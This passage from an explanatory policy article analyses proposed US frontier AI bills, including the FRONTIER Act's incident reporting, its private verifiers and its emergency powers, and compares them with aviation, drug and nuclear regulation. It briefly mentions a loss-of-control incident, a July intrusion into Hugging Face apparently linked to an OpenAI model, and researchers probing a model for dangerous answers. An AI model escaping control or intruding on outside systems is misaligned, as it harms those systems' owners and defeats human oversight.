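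Unlike California's law, the FRONTIER Act also counts a loss of control as a reportable incident even if nobody is killed or injured. Under the Act, OpenAI would probably have had to report the July intrusion into Hugging Face. The Act's emergency power depends on the developer or its verifier recognizing the danger, so it is less clear that the Act would have helped in June, when OpenAI's staff had seen the warning signs but did not understand them.

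### Aviation, drugs and nuclear power

People who want a regulator often point to other dangerous industries. The Associated Press contrasted AI with cars, which the government crash-tests to measure how well they protect people. But American car makers certify their own vehicles and can sell them without federal approval, and the government can later order a recall, so car regulation resembles the FRONTIER Act more than a licensing system.

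Aircraft, new drugs and nuclear reactors need approval in advance. This works partly because regulators can estimate how dangerous a product is. Aviation authorities expect any failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Engineers can't test an aircraft for that long, so they estimate the risk by combining the known failure rates of its parts. Nuclear regulators calculate the chance of a meltdown in a similar way, and drug companies run controlled trials.

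A model has no pumps or valves with known failure rates. Testers have to try it many times, and simple statistics limit what they can learn. If *n* independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Suppose testers send a model three million requests and get no dangerous answer:

3 ÷ 3,000,000 = 1 in a million

A service that handles a billion requests a day could therefore still give 1,000 dangerous answers daily. The actual risk is higher because attackers look for requests that work, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, rather than choosing them at random.

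Drug regulators have the same difficulty with rare side effects. A trial of 3,000 patients can miss a reaction that affects one in a thousand. Regulators approve drugs anyway because they can watch for harm afterward and withdraw a drug if they find it. An AI regulator could do the same with a model that runs on the developer's servers, but not with one whose weights have been published. Withdrawal would also come too late if the first serious failure was a catastrophe.

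Tests are better at proving that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. One demonstration that a model helps a beginner grow a virus can justify blocking it, even if no number of passed tests can prove a model safe. This supports a power to block models more than it supports safety certificates.

The older regulators also have experts of their own. The Food and Drug Administration employs doctors and statisticians who reanalyze companies' trial data, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every operating plant. The Federal Aviation Administration relies more on manufacturers' employees to check aircraft on its behalf. Its staff did not fully understand the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software before two crashes involving that software killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

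A new AI office would lack the aviation agency's decades of experience and would probably depend on developers even more. Oversight may also get harder. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, said in WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

### Capture, delay and staffing

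The FRONTIER Act would use private verifiers to prevent capture, but each developer would hire the firm that judges it, which creates a new version of the problem. To limit this risk, the bill would require verifiers to prove that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its license if a model it approved turned out to be inadequately protected, and Congress's audit office would report every year on the verifiers' independence. These rules may not be enough, but developers have more control under voluntary testing, where they can limit outside evaluators' access or skip their evaluations, according to the Associated Press.

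Delay is a serious objection to the 2024 bill, since three months is a long time when rivals release new models several times a year. R Street reported that President Trump dropped a 90-day review from his June order after companies warned that it would help China. The bill did not require the office to review every model, so the office could have reduced the delay by reviewing only those with alarming test results. Emergency orders avoid the delay for most models, but an order cannot recall weights that a developer has already published.

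Staffing may be the FRONTIER Act's biggest practical weakness. A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, lists the office's duties, which include writing several sets of rules within 180 days, licensing verifiers and reviewing incident reports. The bill creates the office's head in a single line of its definitions. The 2024 bill authorized $50 million, let its office hire up to 50 people outside the usual hiring rules and required other agencies to lend it staff. Congress could easily copy those provisions, but finding the engineers would take longer than 180 days, so the office would be writing its most technical rules before most of them arrived.

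### Political misuse and presidential control

The June order is the best evidence that an administration might misuse a power to block models. R Street warned that such an order becomes a "standing policy tool" that any later administration can use against an inconvenient company. A new statute could increase the risk of misuse, because it would let officials cut off Americans as well as foreigners.

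The usual reply is that the government already has much of this power in practice, and a statute could at least limit it. Rozenshtein argued in June that if the government wants to switch models on and off, Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process. Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick would have had to explain his reasons in writing and defend them at a hearing. This protection is limited because the same official would still make the decision, and his first order could last 45 days, compared with 18 days for the export restrictions on Anthropic's models. A secretary could therefore badly hurt a company before a court had time to rule.

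Congress has traditionally protected some regulators from politics by forbidding the president to dismiss them without good cause, but a new AI commission could not count on this protection. The Supreme Court upheld it for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) but ruled it out for the single head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2020. In May 2025 the Court let Trump remove members of two multi-member boards while their lawsuits continued. That December the justices heard *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the administration asked them to overrule the 1935 decision.

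The House and Senate bills described above would place their powers in departments whose secretaries the president can fire. Any independence from the president would have to come from procedure, such as a duty to publish findings and a court's power to review an order.

### Open models

Both Senate bills treat publishing a model's weights as deployment. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also applies to anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use, and the 2024 bill applied to anyone who fine-tuned one (trained it further for a particular purpose). A small company that downloaded and adapted a frontier model could therefore have the same duties as OpenAI. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day is the same for companies of any size.

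The main reason to review open models before release is that nobody can withdraw them afterwards, and this applies mostly to the original developer. Congress could exempt most later modifications and still require review of those that add a dangerous ability or remove safeguards. The FRONTIER Act would require less of small companies, which would only have to publish a short safety report on each new model and report critical incidents. None of these bills could easily stop Americans from downloading a dangerous model that a Chinese company had published.

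### Prospects after the November elections

Every bill in the current Congress lapses on January 3, 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, according to Lau and colleagues. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everyone else voted with their party.

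National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* noted that these numbers favor bipartisan bills such as the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Senator Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, said he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk," according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

Democrats have not yet agreed on a design. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to succeed Cruz, wants enforceable standards from NIST, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Others have suggested a federal charter like a bank's. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. The request is not binding, but the new majorities will be able to issue subpoenas.

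The FRONTIER Act would also override state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, including those in California, New York and Illinois. Many Democrats may reject this trade-off. Democratic proposals generally let states go further than federal law, according to National Law Review. Removing the override could win Democratic support but lose some of the Republican votes the bill needs in the Senate.
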